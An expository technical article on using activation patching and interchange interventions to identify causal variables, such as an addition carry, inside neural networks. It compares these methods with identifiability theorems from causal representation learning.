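# Activation patching and interchange interventions as interventional data for identifying causal variables inside neural networks

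## What does it mean to identify a causal variable inside a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, and researchers try out its methods on tasks such as two-digit addition. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured an accuracy of 99.1% on these sums for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. A schoolchild adds the ones digits, carries a one if they come to 10 or more, and then adds the tens digits and any carried one. Correct answers alone cannot show whether the network does the same or uses a different method that is right just as often, such as combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit.

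To find the carry in a network that adds numbers, researchers look for some part of its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, that meets two conditions. That part must take one value when the ones digits sum to 10 or more and another when they don't, and the rest of the network must use that value to produce the tens digit. A quantity that tracks the carry perfectly but isn't used in any later computation would meet only the first condition.

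### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables with a function for each one, its mechanism, which computes the variable from certain other variables, its parents. Many such models also contain random noise. A neural network fits the description without any noise. Its variables are the input, the activations in each layer and the output, and in the simplest networks each mechanism is a weighted sum of the parents passed through a fixed non-linear function. Write h for the vector of activations at one layer. Everything before that layer is then a function f that turns the input x into h, and everything after it is a function g that turns h into the output y:

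$$h = f(x), \qquad y = g(h)$$

Both functions are stored in a file on the researcher's computer. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) remark that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about such a system. They contrast networks, whose small parts scientists can measure and adjust exactly, with the weather, brains and economies, where scientists can do neither. A hard intervention on a network, which sets a variable to a constant regardless of its parents' values, amounts to overwriting a number in memory.

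A layer of a language model has thousands of activations, and none of them comes with a label such as "carry" (the digit carried in addition). Geiger and colleagues developed the causal abstraction framework to address this problem. It states the conditions under which a small, readable causal model is a faithful simplification of a large, unreadable one.

### One activation patch, step by step

The basic experiment is activation patching, which replaces activations in the network's run on a base input with activations from its run on a source input. Here the base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47.

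1. *Source run.* The researcher runs the network on 30 + 47 and saves the activations at the chosen layer, h_s.
2. *Base run.* She runs the network on 17 + 25 as far as the same layer, which gives h_b.
3. *Replacement.* She overwrites some entries of h_b with the corresponding entries of h_s. If she overwrites only entry i, the altered vector is $(h_{b,1}, \dots, h_{s,i}, \dots, h_{b,d})$, where d is the length of the vector.
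4. *Continued computation.* The network computes its remaining layers from the altered vector. Its weights stay as they were.
5. *Metric.* She compares the new output with the old one. A common measure is the difference between two logits, the scores that a language model gives to candidate next words before it turns them into probabilities.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", measuring the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". Patching only locates information that differs between the two prompts. If the source were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, patching would locate the activations that store the language, not the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda also list other names for the technique, including causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention.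 The last term also has a narrower meaning, which will matter below.

The new sum depends on what the overwritten entries held. If they held only the carry, 42 would become 32, because 30 + 47 has no carry and the network would still be adding the digits of 17 and 25. If they held the finished tens digit, the sum would be 72. If they held the finished ones digit, it would be 47, and if they held the whole answer, 77. A metric that measured only the distance from 42 would register a large effect in all four cases. That effect shows that the entries matter for this pair of inputs. To learn what they hold, the researcher needs to compare the network's output with a prediction.

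### The high-level model and the matching swap

The prediction comes from a high-level model, a small causal model that the network is supposed to implement. Its intermediate variables are the high-level variables. For addition, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the school algorithm. If the first number has tens digit $a_{10}$ and ones digit $a_1$, and the second has $b_{10}$ and $b_1$, then

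$$C = 1 \text{ if } a_1 + b_1 \ge 10, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$\text{tens} = a_{10} + b_{10} + C, \qquad \text{ones} = (a_1 + b_1) \bmod 10$$

(The benchmark's text has the carry begin at sums "greater than 10", which would miss 5 + 5.)

A swap in this model means working out C on the source and using it in the base. Let c(x) be the carry for input x, and let a(x, C) be the answer that the model gives for input x when the carry is C. The predicted output is

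$$y_{\text{high}} = a\big(x_b,\, c(x_s)\big)$$

For the pair above, the source 30 + 47 has C = 0. The base keeps its digits but takes this value of C, so the tens come to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, the ones to 12 mod 10 = 2, and the prediction is 32. With the roles reversed, 30 + 47 takes C = 1, although its own ones digits don't produce a carry, and the prediction is 87. A patch is an interchange intervention in the narrower sense when a researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks the result against such a prediction.

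The corresponding swap is harder to define because the carry may lie along a direction that combines many entries of h, rather than occupying particular ones. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this problem with a toy model that computes "x1 and x2" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden activations are those inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each activation mixes both inputs. The later part of the model undoes the rotation and outputs 1 only if the recovered inputs add up to 2.

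With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the high-level prediction for swapping in x1 is "1 and 1", which is 1. The hidden vectors are about (0.34, 0.94) for the base and (1.28, 0.60) for the source. Copying the first activation from the source into the base gives (1.28, 0.94). The model un-rotates this to roughly (0.88, 1.32), which matches no input, and outputs 0. If the researcher instead rotates both vectors back, swaps the first coordinate, and rotates the result forward again, she gets (1.28, 0.60), the hidden vector for (1, 1). The output is then 1 as predicted, because the model does contain x1, though not in any single activation.

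The function that makes this change of coordinates is the alignment map, written φ. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, define it as a bijection on the activations of a layer, which means that it loses no information and that the researcher can always undo it. If K is the set of new coordinates that stand for the carry, the swap in the network is

$$\tilde h = \varphi^{-1}\big([\varphi(h_s)]_K,\ [\varphi(h_b)]_{\text{rest}}\big), \qquad y_{\text{net}} = g(\tilde h)$$

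In the toy model, φ is the rotation by minus 20 degrees. In a trained network, nobody knows φ beforehand, so researchers usually train one, most often a rotation, to make the two outputs agree as often as possible.

Interchange intervention accuracy measures that agreement. Over a set D of base and source pairs it is the share for which network and high-level model give the same output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x_b,\,x_s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_{\text{net}} = y_{\text{high}}\,\big]$$

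The bracket equals 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they do not. Geiger and colleagues note that if base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to input-output agreement. The swap also leaves the predicted output unchanged when two different inputs share a carry. On randomly chosen sums the carries agree about half the time, so a patch with no effect would match the prediction on about half of the pairs, provided the network adds correctly.

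Scores for the carry variable in *MIB* are low. The best of five methods, at the best layer, reached 65% on Llama-3.1 and 44% on Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google. *MIB* treats the Gemma-2 results as no better than chance and finds only faint signs of success for Llama-3.1. The low scores could mean that these networks have no carry variable or that they encode it in a form the tested methods cannot express, and *MIB* leaves both explanations open.

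### What the evidence can separate

If some other map scored 100%, whether the researcher could claim to have found the carry would depend on identifiability. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define this through equivalence classes. Hypotheses belong to the same class if the researcher cannot distinguish them using the available interactions with the network. A quantity is identifiable up to that class if it has the same value for every member of a class and different values for different classes. Measuring it then identifies the class, but not which member is true. For example, someone who hears only the total of two dice can identify the total, but cannot learn which two numbers made a 7, however many times they hear it. More data of the same kind reduces statistical error but does not make the class smaller.

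Interchange interventions always leave some of this ambiguity, and part of it is harmless. Suppose one coordinate of φ(h) is 0 without a carry and 1 with it. Multiply that coordinate by −3, so that its values are 0 and −3. Swapping the new coordinate and mapping back gives the same altered vector as before, and hence the same output, for every pair of inputs. The same holds for any invertible recoding of the coordinates in K among themselves, and of the remaining coordinates among themselves, because mapping back undoes the recoding after the swap. No experiment of this type can determine the variable's scale or sign, and nobody needs it to, so the variable is identifiable up to rescaling at best.

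A class can also contain hypotheses that differ in substance. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a text collection in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method applied to these texts will recover some blend of the two, and researchers cannot separate them using these data. A researcher therefore has to know which other variables would have passed the same tests before claiming that a coordinate is the carry.

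### Wiring, effects and correspondence

Three different things go by the name of causal knowledge about a network, and papers on interpretability can slide from one to another.

The wiring is the set of mechanisms: which activation feeds which, and with what weight. It is known in full before the first experiment.

The effect of a patch is the change in output when particular entries are set to particular values. Researchers can compute this effect by running the network, so they don't have to infer it. Estimating the average effect over all possible prompts requires a sample, but the uncertainty is ordinary sampling error. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. If intervening on a layer makes the model refuse, a researcher can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that she has found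 *the* refusal mechanism.

The correspondence between activations and high-level variables specifies which coordinates, under which φ, play the role of the carry, if any do. It is not given by the weights or by a list of patch effects. Geiger and colleagues' running example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. Geiger and colleagues first set the weights of a small network by hand, so that four activations handle the first pair and four others the second. Three shapes give 81 inputs and therefore 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and they confirm in code that the network and algorithm agree under every such swap. Then they train a network of the same design on the task. Its weights are just as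 easy to inspect and its patch effects just as easy to compute, but the weights give no hint of whether it implements the algorithm. They had to search for a rotation that revealed the two variables.

For addition, the correspondence may exist in one network and be absent from another that is equally good at the task. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) covers 46 small networks trained from scratch on arithmetic with 5 to 15 digits, many of them more than 99.999% accurate, and reports causal evidence that they compute carry values and combine them across digits. *MIB* found almost no sign of a carry variable in Llama-3.1, which learned arithmetic from ordinary text. Sutter and colleagues later obtained strong control over the carry in the same model with a slightly more flexible map, but they argue in *Parasite Features* that the network does not use what the map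 found. In their view, a match under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a claim about a variable. From here on, identifying a causal variable inside a network means establishing the correspondence.

Causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, studies a problem that looks similar. It assumes that an unknown mixing function turns unobserved latent variables into data, as the positions of objects in a room turn into the pixels of a photograph. Without further assumptions, the data do not determine the latent variables. But researchers in the field have proved that an analyst can recover these variables, up to simple changes such as reordering and rescaling, from data collected under several interventions on them. A patch is also an intervention, and a far more precise one than most sciences can make. However, the interventions in the proofs act on the latent variables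 themselves, whereas a patch acts on activations, which the researcher can already see. She does not know in advance which high-level variable a patch changes, or whether it changes one at all. Can patches still help her recover high-level variables in a similar way?

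## What do interventions on latent variables prove?

Proofs in causal representation learning assume that the latent variables $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ follow a structural causal model and that an unknown mixing function g turns them into data, $x = g(z)$. (Here x is the data an analyst observes, not a network's input, and g is unrelated to a network's later layers.) *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan et al., 2022) uses pictures of two balls in a box. The latent variables are the balls' coordinates, the first ball's position influences the second's, and x consists of the pixels. The analyst wants to use the pixels to recover the coordinates and the graph of which coordinate affects which.

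Her data come from several environments. In the observational environment nobody intervenes. In each of the others an intervention changes how some latent variable gets its value, while g and all other mechanisms stay as they were. Hard interventions, also called perfect, here include those that draw the variable from a new distribution instead of setting it to a constant, as long as its parents no longer affect it. A soft intervention changes the mechanism but may leave the dependence on the parents in place. The analyst usually doesn't know which variable an intervention targets. Nor does she see the same scene before and after it. She gets a separate sample of scenes from each environment, so her data are unpaired. (Paired data permit stronger theorems.)

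### Why observational data are not enough

If latent variables z and a mixing function g fit the data, then so do b(z) and $g \circ b^{-1}$, for any invertible function b. The new pair generates exactly the same data because the new mixing function first undoes b and then applies g.

Requiring the latent variables to be independent does not help much. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $x = (z_1 + z_2,\ z_1 - z_2)$. Then $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, each with variance 2, and since they are jointly Gaussian they are also independent. After division by √2 they have variance 1, so they could equally well be the latent variables, as could any rotation of $z_1$ and $z_2$. However, a classical theorem shows that independent latent variables can be recovered from observational data if they are non-Gaussian and the mixing is linear. Ahuja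 and colleagues extend this result to dependent variables, as long as each is bounded and its range doesn't depend on the values of the others.

Causal arrows between latent variables add a further ambiguity. Every latent variable is ultimately a function of noise terms, so the analyst can treat the noise terms as the latent variables and the arrows as part of the mixing function. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) shows that every linear model has a counterpart with no arrows that fits the observational data equally well. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) gives an example in which every possible causal graph can explain the observational data, even though it restricts the mixing function to polynomials.

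### One intervention, worked through

Return to the two Gaussian variables, and let an intervention raise the variance of $z_1$ from 1 to 4. The covariance matrices of x before and after are

$$\Sigma_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The analyst inverts both and subtracts:

$$\Sigma_0^{-1} - \Sigma_1^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.3125 & -0.1875 \\ -0.1875 & 0.3125 \end{pmatrix} = 0.1875 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

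The result has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single direction, here (1, 1). She therefore computes $x_1 + x_2$, which equals $2z_1$. She has recovered $z_1$ up to a constant factor without knowing the mixing function or the target of the intervention.

This works because the inverse covariance of x is a sum with one term for each latent variable. If $z_i = h_i \cdot x$, so that $h_i$ is the vector that reads $z_i$ off the data, the sum for independent variables is

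$$\Sigma^{-1} = \sum_i \frac{h_i h_i^\top}{\mathrm{var}(z_i)}$$

A change in one variance changes one term, and subtraction leaves only that term. (The difference between the covariances themselves would give the direction in which $z_1$ moves x. The two directions coincide in this example, but in general they differ.)

The intervention on $z_1$ doesn't determine the other variable. Let $w = z_1 + z_2$, and suppose that $z_1$ causes $w$, with $z_2$ as the noise in $w$, and that the data are $x = (w,\ 2z_1 - w)$. This model has an arrow from $z_1$ to $w$, but it yields the same $x$ in both environments as the original model, which has no arrow between its latent variables. Squires and colleagues open with an example of this kind and prove that with $d$ latent variables and fewer than $d$ interventions, there are always cases in which two different models fit all the data.

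A second intervention can distinguish the two models. For example, it could cut its target off from any parents and draw the target's value from a Gaussian with variance 4. If the target is $z_2$, the difference between the inverse covariances is 0.1875 times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which again has rank one. If the target is w, the difference has rows (0, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25) and rank two. Squires and colleagues prove that, under linear mixing with any number of variables, the rank is one if the target has no parents and two if it has some, provided that an intervention on a variable with parents changes more than the variance of its noise.

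They turn the pattern into an algorithm that first finds the environments whose difference has rank one, since their targets have no parents, and records their directions. It then removes these directions from the remaining differences. If only one dimension of a difference is left, all the target's parents have already been found, and the algorithm adds that target to the list. It repeats this until it has placed every variable.

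### The same argument for curved mixing

Inverse covariances are of little use if g is non-linear, but there is a more general quantity that behaves in the same way. The joint density of the latent variables is a product with one factor for each variable, its density given its parents. An intervention on $z_i$ replaces only the i-th factor. Going from z to x multiplies the densities in both environments by the same volume term, which cancels when the analyst divides one by the other:

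$$\log p^{(i)}(x) - \log p^{(0)}(x) = \log \frac{\tilde p_i(z_i \mid \text{parents})}{p_i(z_i \mid \text{parents})}, \qquad z = g^{-1}(x)$$

Here $p^{(0)}$ is the density in the observational environment, $p^{(i)}$ is the density under the intervention, and $\tilde p_i$ is the new factor. She can estimate the left side from her samples. The right side depends only on the target and its parents, regardless of how many other variables there are. In the worked example, the right side equals a constant plus $0.09375\,(x_1 + x_2)^2$, which again singles out $x_1 + x_2$.

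In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) apply this to Gaussian latent variables that depend on each other linearly. The mixing function may be any smooth, injective function, meaning that no two settings of z give the same x. The log-ratio is then a quadratic function of z. One intervention on each latent variable gives enough of these quadratics to determine g up to an invertible linear map. The result of Squires and colleagues then solves the remaining linear mixing problem. If every intervention is hard, the analyst recovers the graph, as well as the latent variables up to their order and scale.

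Without the Gaussian assumption, hard interventions on each latent variable may not reveal whether one causes the other. Buchholz and colleagues construct a case with two independent latent variables, each uniform between −1 and 1. Two hard interventions each widen one variable's range to between −3 and 3. A model in which one variable causes the other produces the same data in all three environments, the original and the two interventions.

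Other theorems make no assumptions about the shape of the distributions but usually require more environments. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) allow arbitrary mechanisms and any smooth, invertible mixing function. For two latent variables, they need an observational environment and one hard intervention on each variable. The difficult part of the proof is ruling out a solution that fits the data but assigns the interventions to the wrong variables. To do this, they assume that the old and new mechanisms are not fine-tuned to each other. With n variables, there are n! − 1 wrong assignments to rule out, and they only conjecture that one intervention per variable is still enough.

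The result for n variables requires two different hard interventions on each variable. The analyst must know which two environments share a target, but not what the target is. She can then compare those two environments with each other instead of with the observational one. The factor for $z_i$ doesn't involve its parents in either environment, so the log-ratio depends on $z_i$ alone. If the log-ratio always rises or always falls with $z_i$, it is a copy of $z_i$ on an unknown scale. Two Gaussians that differ only in mean satisfy this condition, but two that differ only in variance don't, because their log-ratio has a turning point at the mean.

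Varici (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, also arrives at two hard interventions per variable for general mixing, and at one per variable for linear mixing. The method compares score functions, the gradients of the log-densities. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, focus on recovering the graph and give conditions under which at most one intervention per hidden variable is enough. Unlike von Kügelgen and colleagues, they don't assume that the analyst knows the number of hidden variables.

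### Interventions that set a constant

When an intervention fixes a variable at a constant, the data from that environment fill only a thin slice of the space, so density ratios don't help. Ahuja and colleagues instead use the slice itself. They assume that g is a polynomial and that the latent variables fill some region of their space rather than a surface within it. They make no other assumptions about the shape of the distribution, and none about the graph.

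They first show that an analyst who fits a polynomial of the right degree recovers z up to an invertible linear map and a shift. Their simplest case has one latent variable and a g of degree two. Both her estimate $\hat z$ and its square must then be polynomials in z of degree at most two. If $\hat z$ had degree two, its square would have degree four, so $\hat z$ must be a linear function of z plus a constant.

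The analyst then looks for a combination of her estimated coordinates that stays constant throughout the interventional data. If the combination included any variable other than the target, it would vary, because the other variables still vary freely in this environment. So it contains only the target, up to scale and shift. The argument is purely geometric, and Ahuja and colleagues point out that it also works if nobody intervened and the analyst merely selected observational pictures with a fixed background colour.

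For general smooth mixing, setting each latent variable to one constant no longer guarantees that the variables can be identified. Buchholz and colleagues prove this with two independent Gaussian variables and two interventional environments, one that sets $z_1 = 0$ and one that sets $z_2 = 0$. All the interventional data lie on the two axes. A function that leaves points near the axes unchanged, but moves points around inside a quadrant while preserving the Gaussian density, changes neither the observational distribution nor the two interventional ones. The analyst can't detect such a function, so she can't recover $z$ even up to a linear map. A polynomial can't move points this way, because a polynomial that leaves every point in some region unchanged leaves all points unchanged.

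Buchholz and colleagues argue that the polynomial theorem doesn't cover every practical case, even though polynomials can approximate any smooth function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. A polynomial can approximate the stirred solution just as closely, so two very different polynomial models can produce almost the same data. The theorem therefore guarantees uniqueness only if the true mixing function is exactly a polynomial of limited degree.

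Experiments with pictures of balls agree with this analysis. The usual measure is the mean correlation between recovered and true latent variables, after matching each to its best counterpart. With polynomial mixing and one constant intervention per variable, Ahuja and colleagues obtained at least 95 out of 100 in every setting. With rendered pictures, one constant per variable gave between 33 and 43. Five different constants per variable raised this to between 77 and 88, and using nine made little further difference. Buchholz and colleagues used one randomised hard intervention per variable on similar pictures and reached 87 to 94. The two studies used different methods and distributions, so their results aren't a clean comparison of constant with random values.

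Even when only one answer fits, an algorithm may also fail to find it. The random interventions in those pictures changed both the mean and the variance, and Buchholz and colleagues report that their training often gets stuck when the mean doesn't change. In a test with linear mixing and no change of mean, a version of their method that used a neural network to undo the mixing scored 5 out of 100, and a purely linear version scored 90.

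### Why hard interventions identify more than soft ones

Suppose $z_1$ causes $w$, so that $w$ is $z_1$ plus noise, and a soft intervention reduces the weight of $z_1$ from 1 to 0.5. The variable $w' = w + z_1$ then depends on $z_1$ with weight 2, which the intervention reduces to 1.5. The model with $w'$ is as legitimate as the model with $w$, because it fits the same data and its second variable is also the target of a soft intervention. The same is true if we add other multiples of $z_1$ to $w$. The analyst can therefore tell that $z_1$ comes before the target, but can identify the target only up to an unknown added multiple of $z_1$.

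A hard intervention on $w$ lets a researcher distinguish $w$ from mixtures of $w$ and $z_1$. Under the intervention, $w$ is independent of $z_1$, but $w' = w + z_1$ and every other mixture of the two still depend on $z_1$. The researcher can therefore identify $w$ by finding the only combination that has become independent of $z_1$.

The least informative soft interventions change only the noise. These include shift interventions, which add an amount to a variable's value without changing how it depends on its parents. Suppose an intervention raises the variance of the noise in w from 1 to 4 and keeps the arrow. That noise is $z_2$, so the data are the same as if the variance of $z_2$ had been raised in the model without arrows. The inverse covariances differ by a matrix of rank one, and she concludes that her target has no parents. Adding a constant to w is likewise indistinguishable from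 adding it to $z_2$. Buchholz and colleagues prove that if every intervention is of this kind, any acyclic graph fits the data. Such interventions still identify the mixing function up to a linear map, but they cannot show which linear combinations are the causal variables.

Soft interventions can do better under other assumptions. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici and Acartürk, 2023) shows that they recover the complete graph under linear mixing if the latent mechanisms are sufficiently non-linear, as small neural networks are. Ahuja and colleagues' theorem depends on the range of values the variables can take. It therefore treats an intervention that weakens the first ball's influence without removing it like a hard one, provided the second ball can then appear anywhere in the box.

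Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that interventional data cannot determine the order or scale of the latent variables, because any reordered or rescaled version has interventions with equally few targets that produce the same data. The exact outcome of an intervention on a recovered variable therefore cannot be predicted, but the strength of each causal influence is the same in every version when measured by an information-theoretic measure. In the table below, "hard" means a randomised hard intervention unless the entry mentions constants.

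| Work | Latent model | Mixing | Interventions | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | linear | linear | one hard per variable | variables and graph |
| Squires and colleagues | linear | linear | one soft per variable, changing the weights of any parents | which variable is an ancestor of which |
| Varici and Acartürk | sufficiently non-linear | linear | one soft per variable | graph |
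| Varici | unrestricted | linear | one hard per variable | variables and graph |
| Varici | unrestricted | general | two hard per variable | variables and graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues | unrestricted, filling a region | polynomial | one constant per variable | variables, up to scale and shift |
| Ahuja and colleagues | unrestricted, filling a region | smooth, invertible | many constants per variable | variables, approximately |
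| Buchholz and colleagues | linear, Gaussian | smooth, injective | one hard per variable | variables and graph |
| Buchholz and colleagues | linear, Gaussian | smooth, injective | one soft per variable, changing the weights of any parents | which variable is an ancestor of which |
| Buchholz and colleagues | linear, Gaussian | smooth, injective | one shift per variable | variables, up to a linear map |
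| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | unrestricted, two variables | smooth, invertible | one hard per variable | variables and graph |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | unrestricted, any number | smooth, invertible | two hard per variable, in known pairs | variables and graph |

### What the theorems take for granted

The theorems in the table differ in their assumptions about distributions and mixing, but they have several premises in common.

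- The mixing function is injective and the same in every environment. If one ball could hide the other completely, many positions of the hidden ball would give the same picture, and no analyst could recover them.
- Some intervention targets every latent variable that the analyst wants to recover. The example with $z_1$ and w shows what happens to a variable that no intervention reaches.
- Each intervention has a single target. If an intervention in the worked example raised both variances to 4, the inverse covariances would differ by 0.375 times the identity matrix, which favours no direction. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) and *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) study interventions with several targets, both under linear mixing.
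- The interventions differ enough from the normal mechanism and, where there are several on one variable, from each other. Von Kügelgen and colleagues require the ratio of old to new density to keep changing as the target's value changes, everywhere in its range.
- The analyst knows the distribution in each environment exactly, as if from unlimited data. Squires and colleagues fitted their model to measurements of lung cancer cells, treating ten mutations of one gene as the interventions, then simulated new data from the fitted model to see whether their algorithm would recover it. They used between 1 million and 100 million samples, because the fitted effects were weaker than those in their earlier simulations.
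- In many of the theorems the latent variables take continuous values and have a density, also under intervention. Ahuja and colleagues allow constants, but even they need the variables to fill a region when nobody intervenes. The carry in an addition is either 0 or 1, so it does neither, and theorems with this premise don't cover it as they stand.

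## What changes when the intervention is on activations?

Most of the theorems above assume that each intervention targets a single latent variable, but overwriting one activation can change several high-level variables at once, as a small example shows.

### One activation, two variables

Suppose a network computes two high-level variables, z₁ and z₂, each either 0 or 1, and one of its layers stores their sum and difference:

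$$h = (z_1 + z_2,\ z_1 - z_2), \qquad z_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2}, \quad z_2 = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{2}$$

This is the mixing function from the Gaussian example above, with activations in place of data. Only four activation vectors ever occur:

| (z₁, z₂) | (h₁, h₂) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

Let the base input have z = (1, 0), so that h = (1, 1). If the researcher patches h₂ from a source with z = (0, 1), the vector becomes (1, −1), which decodes to (0, 1), so overwriting one number changes both variables. If she instead patches h₁ from a source with z = (0, 0), the vector becomes (0, 1), which decodes to (0.5, −0.5). No input produces this activation, so it is off-support.

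No choice of base and source inputs gives a patch that changes only one variable. Adding δ to h₁ moves both z₁ and z₂ by δ/2, and adding δ to h₂ moves z₁ by δ/2 and z₂ by −δ/2. With four base inputs, four source inputs and two activations, there are 32 possible patches. Twelve leave the vector unchanged, four flip both variables, and sixteen produce a vector that no input generates.

To change only z₁ from 1 to 0 on this base, she would have to overwrite both activations, taking h from (1, 1) to (0, 0). If z₂ were 1, the same change would take h from (2, 0) to (1, −1), so no fixed pair of numbers works for every input. Geiger and colleagues point out that hard and soft interventions in general can't isolate a quantity that is spread over several activations which also carry other quantities, because these interventions replace an activation's mechanism entirely. They therefore define a broader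 operation, the interventional, which builds new mechanisms out of the old ones. Here, setting z₁ to 0 replaces h₁ with (h₁ − h₂)/2 and h₂ with (h₂ − h₁)/2. Some families of such operations behave exactly like hard interventions on re-described variables. For instance, the researcher can set z₁ and z₂ in either order with the same result, and a later setting of z₁ replaces an earlier one. But she can write down the operation only if she already has the alignment map, which is what she is trying to find.

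The algebra doesn't determine which description is right. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* re-describes the positions p₁ and p₂ of two particles on a line as C = 2p₁ + p₂ and D = p₁ + 2p₂. An intervention that is local in one description, meaning that it changes only one variable, changes both variables in the other. With the particles at 2 and 3, C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6, while lowering C to 4 and keeping D at 8 moves the particles to 0 and 4.

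For the particles, Spirtes sees a physical reason to prefer the positions. The particles are in different places, so reliably changing C alone would take a signal faster than light. He doesn't think location helps in psychology or economics, where properties such as inflation and GDP don't occupy separate regions of space. It doesn't help much with networks either, because each activation has its own place in memory, so choosing variables by location would mean preferring the activations to the carry, whatever the network computes. A program can also read two activations and overwrite both as easily as one.

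### The two settings compared

| | Causal representation learning | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention acts on | a latent variable | activations |
| Does the experimenter know the target? | usually not | she knows the activations, but not the high-level variables |
| Source of the new values | a new mechanism, which she doesn't know | a run on another input that she chose |
| She then observes | data generated from the changed latent variables | the output and all later activations |
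| She knows beforehand | the general type of mixing function | every weight |
| She wants to find | the latent variables and their graph | the alignment map, if the high-level model fits at all |
| Can she repeat the same case? | no, she has separate samples | yes, exactly |

In the example with pictures of two balls, an intervention in the theorems moves a ball, and the camera then takes a new picture. The unknown mixing function determines how all the pixels change together. A patch is more like pasting a piece of one photograph onto another. The result may look as if someone had moved the ball if the piece happens to contain a whole ball and nothing else, but a piece containing half a ball produces a picture that the camera could never have taken.

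### Why the patched activations are not the evidence

Many of the proofs isolate the target of an intervention through the log-ratio of the data's densities before and after it. The same calculation on patched activations yields nothing new. Suppose the researcher draws base and source inputs independently from the same distribution and patches entry i. The altered vector takes $h_i$ from the source and all other entries from the base, so its density $\tilde p$ is the product of two densities that she already had:

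$$\log \tilde p(h) - \log p(h) = \log p(h_i) - \log p(h_i \mid h_{\text{rest}})$$

Everything on the right describes ordinary runs of the network. She could calculate it without making a single patch.

In the example, if all four inputs are equally likely and she patches h₂, the most common altered vector is (1, 0), which no input produces. It occurs with probability 1/4 because she draws base and source independently. If she paired only inputs with the same h₁, it would never occur. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which develops statistical tests for causal claims about networks, treats the distribution of patches in this way, as the population of tests over which a researcher averages her metric.

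The evidence has to come from how the later layers respond. Suppose three networks share the layer h, but the first outputs z₁, the second outputs z₂, and the third outputs 1 if exactly one of the two variables is 1. Patching h₂ from the source (0, 1) into the base (1, 0), as before, changes the first network's output from 1 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1. The third network still outputs 1, so a researcher who looked only at its output would conclude that the patch had done nothing, although it flipped both variables. If she looked only at the first network's output, she might conclude that h₂ holds z₁, which is also wrong.

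Another disadvantage of the response is that it can depend on every latent variable, whereas the density ratio involves only the target and its parents. If a network outputs 1 only when both z₁ and z₂ are 1, changing z₁ alters the output only when z₂ is 1. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the paths it takes. It shows that patching estimates a component's natural indirect effect, which also includes interactions with the state of other components. In GPT-2, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the recipient's name, components that matter only when others are in a certain state either don't show up at all or look more important than they are. The paper recommends measuring the interactions instead of trying to eliminate them, because large ones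 are a sign that the conclusions depend on the prompt and that testing components one at a time will miss some mechanisms.

A successful patch can still leave much unknown, as an experiment on a large model shows. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. They patched attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLPs, which process each position separately, using activations from a question with a different correct letter. Patching 45 of these nodes together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

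This showed which nodes mattered, but not what information they carried. To find that out, the researchers compressed the signals inside some of the attention heads to three dimensions and tested the compressed signals on altered prompts. The signals seemed to encode something like "the Nth item in a list". That description worked well for answers labelled A to D, but only partly explained what the heads did when the labels were random letters.

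### What the researcher gains from an open network

In other respects the researcher has large advantages over the analyst in the theorems. She doesn't need to estimate densities from samples, and she can test as many activation vectors as her computing resources allow. She can also run the same input with and without a patch, so any difference in the output is due to the patch.

Unlike the analyst, who never sees z, she also knows the values of the variable she is looking for, because the school algorithm gives the carry for every sum.

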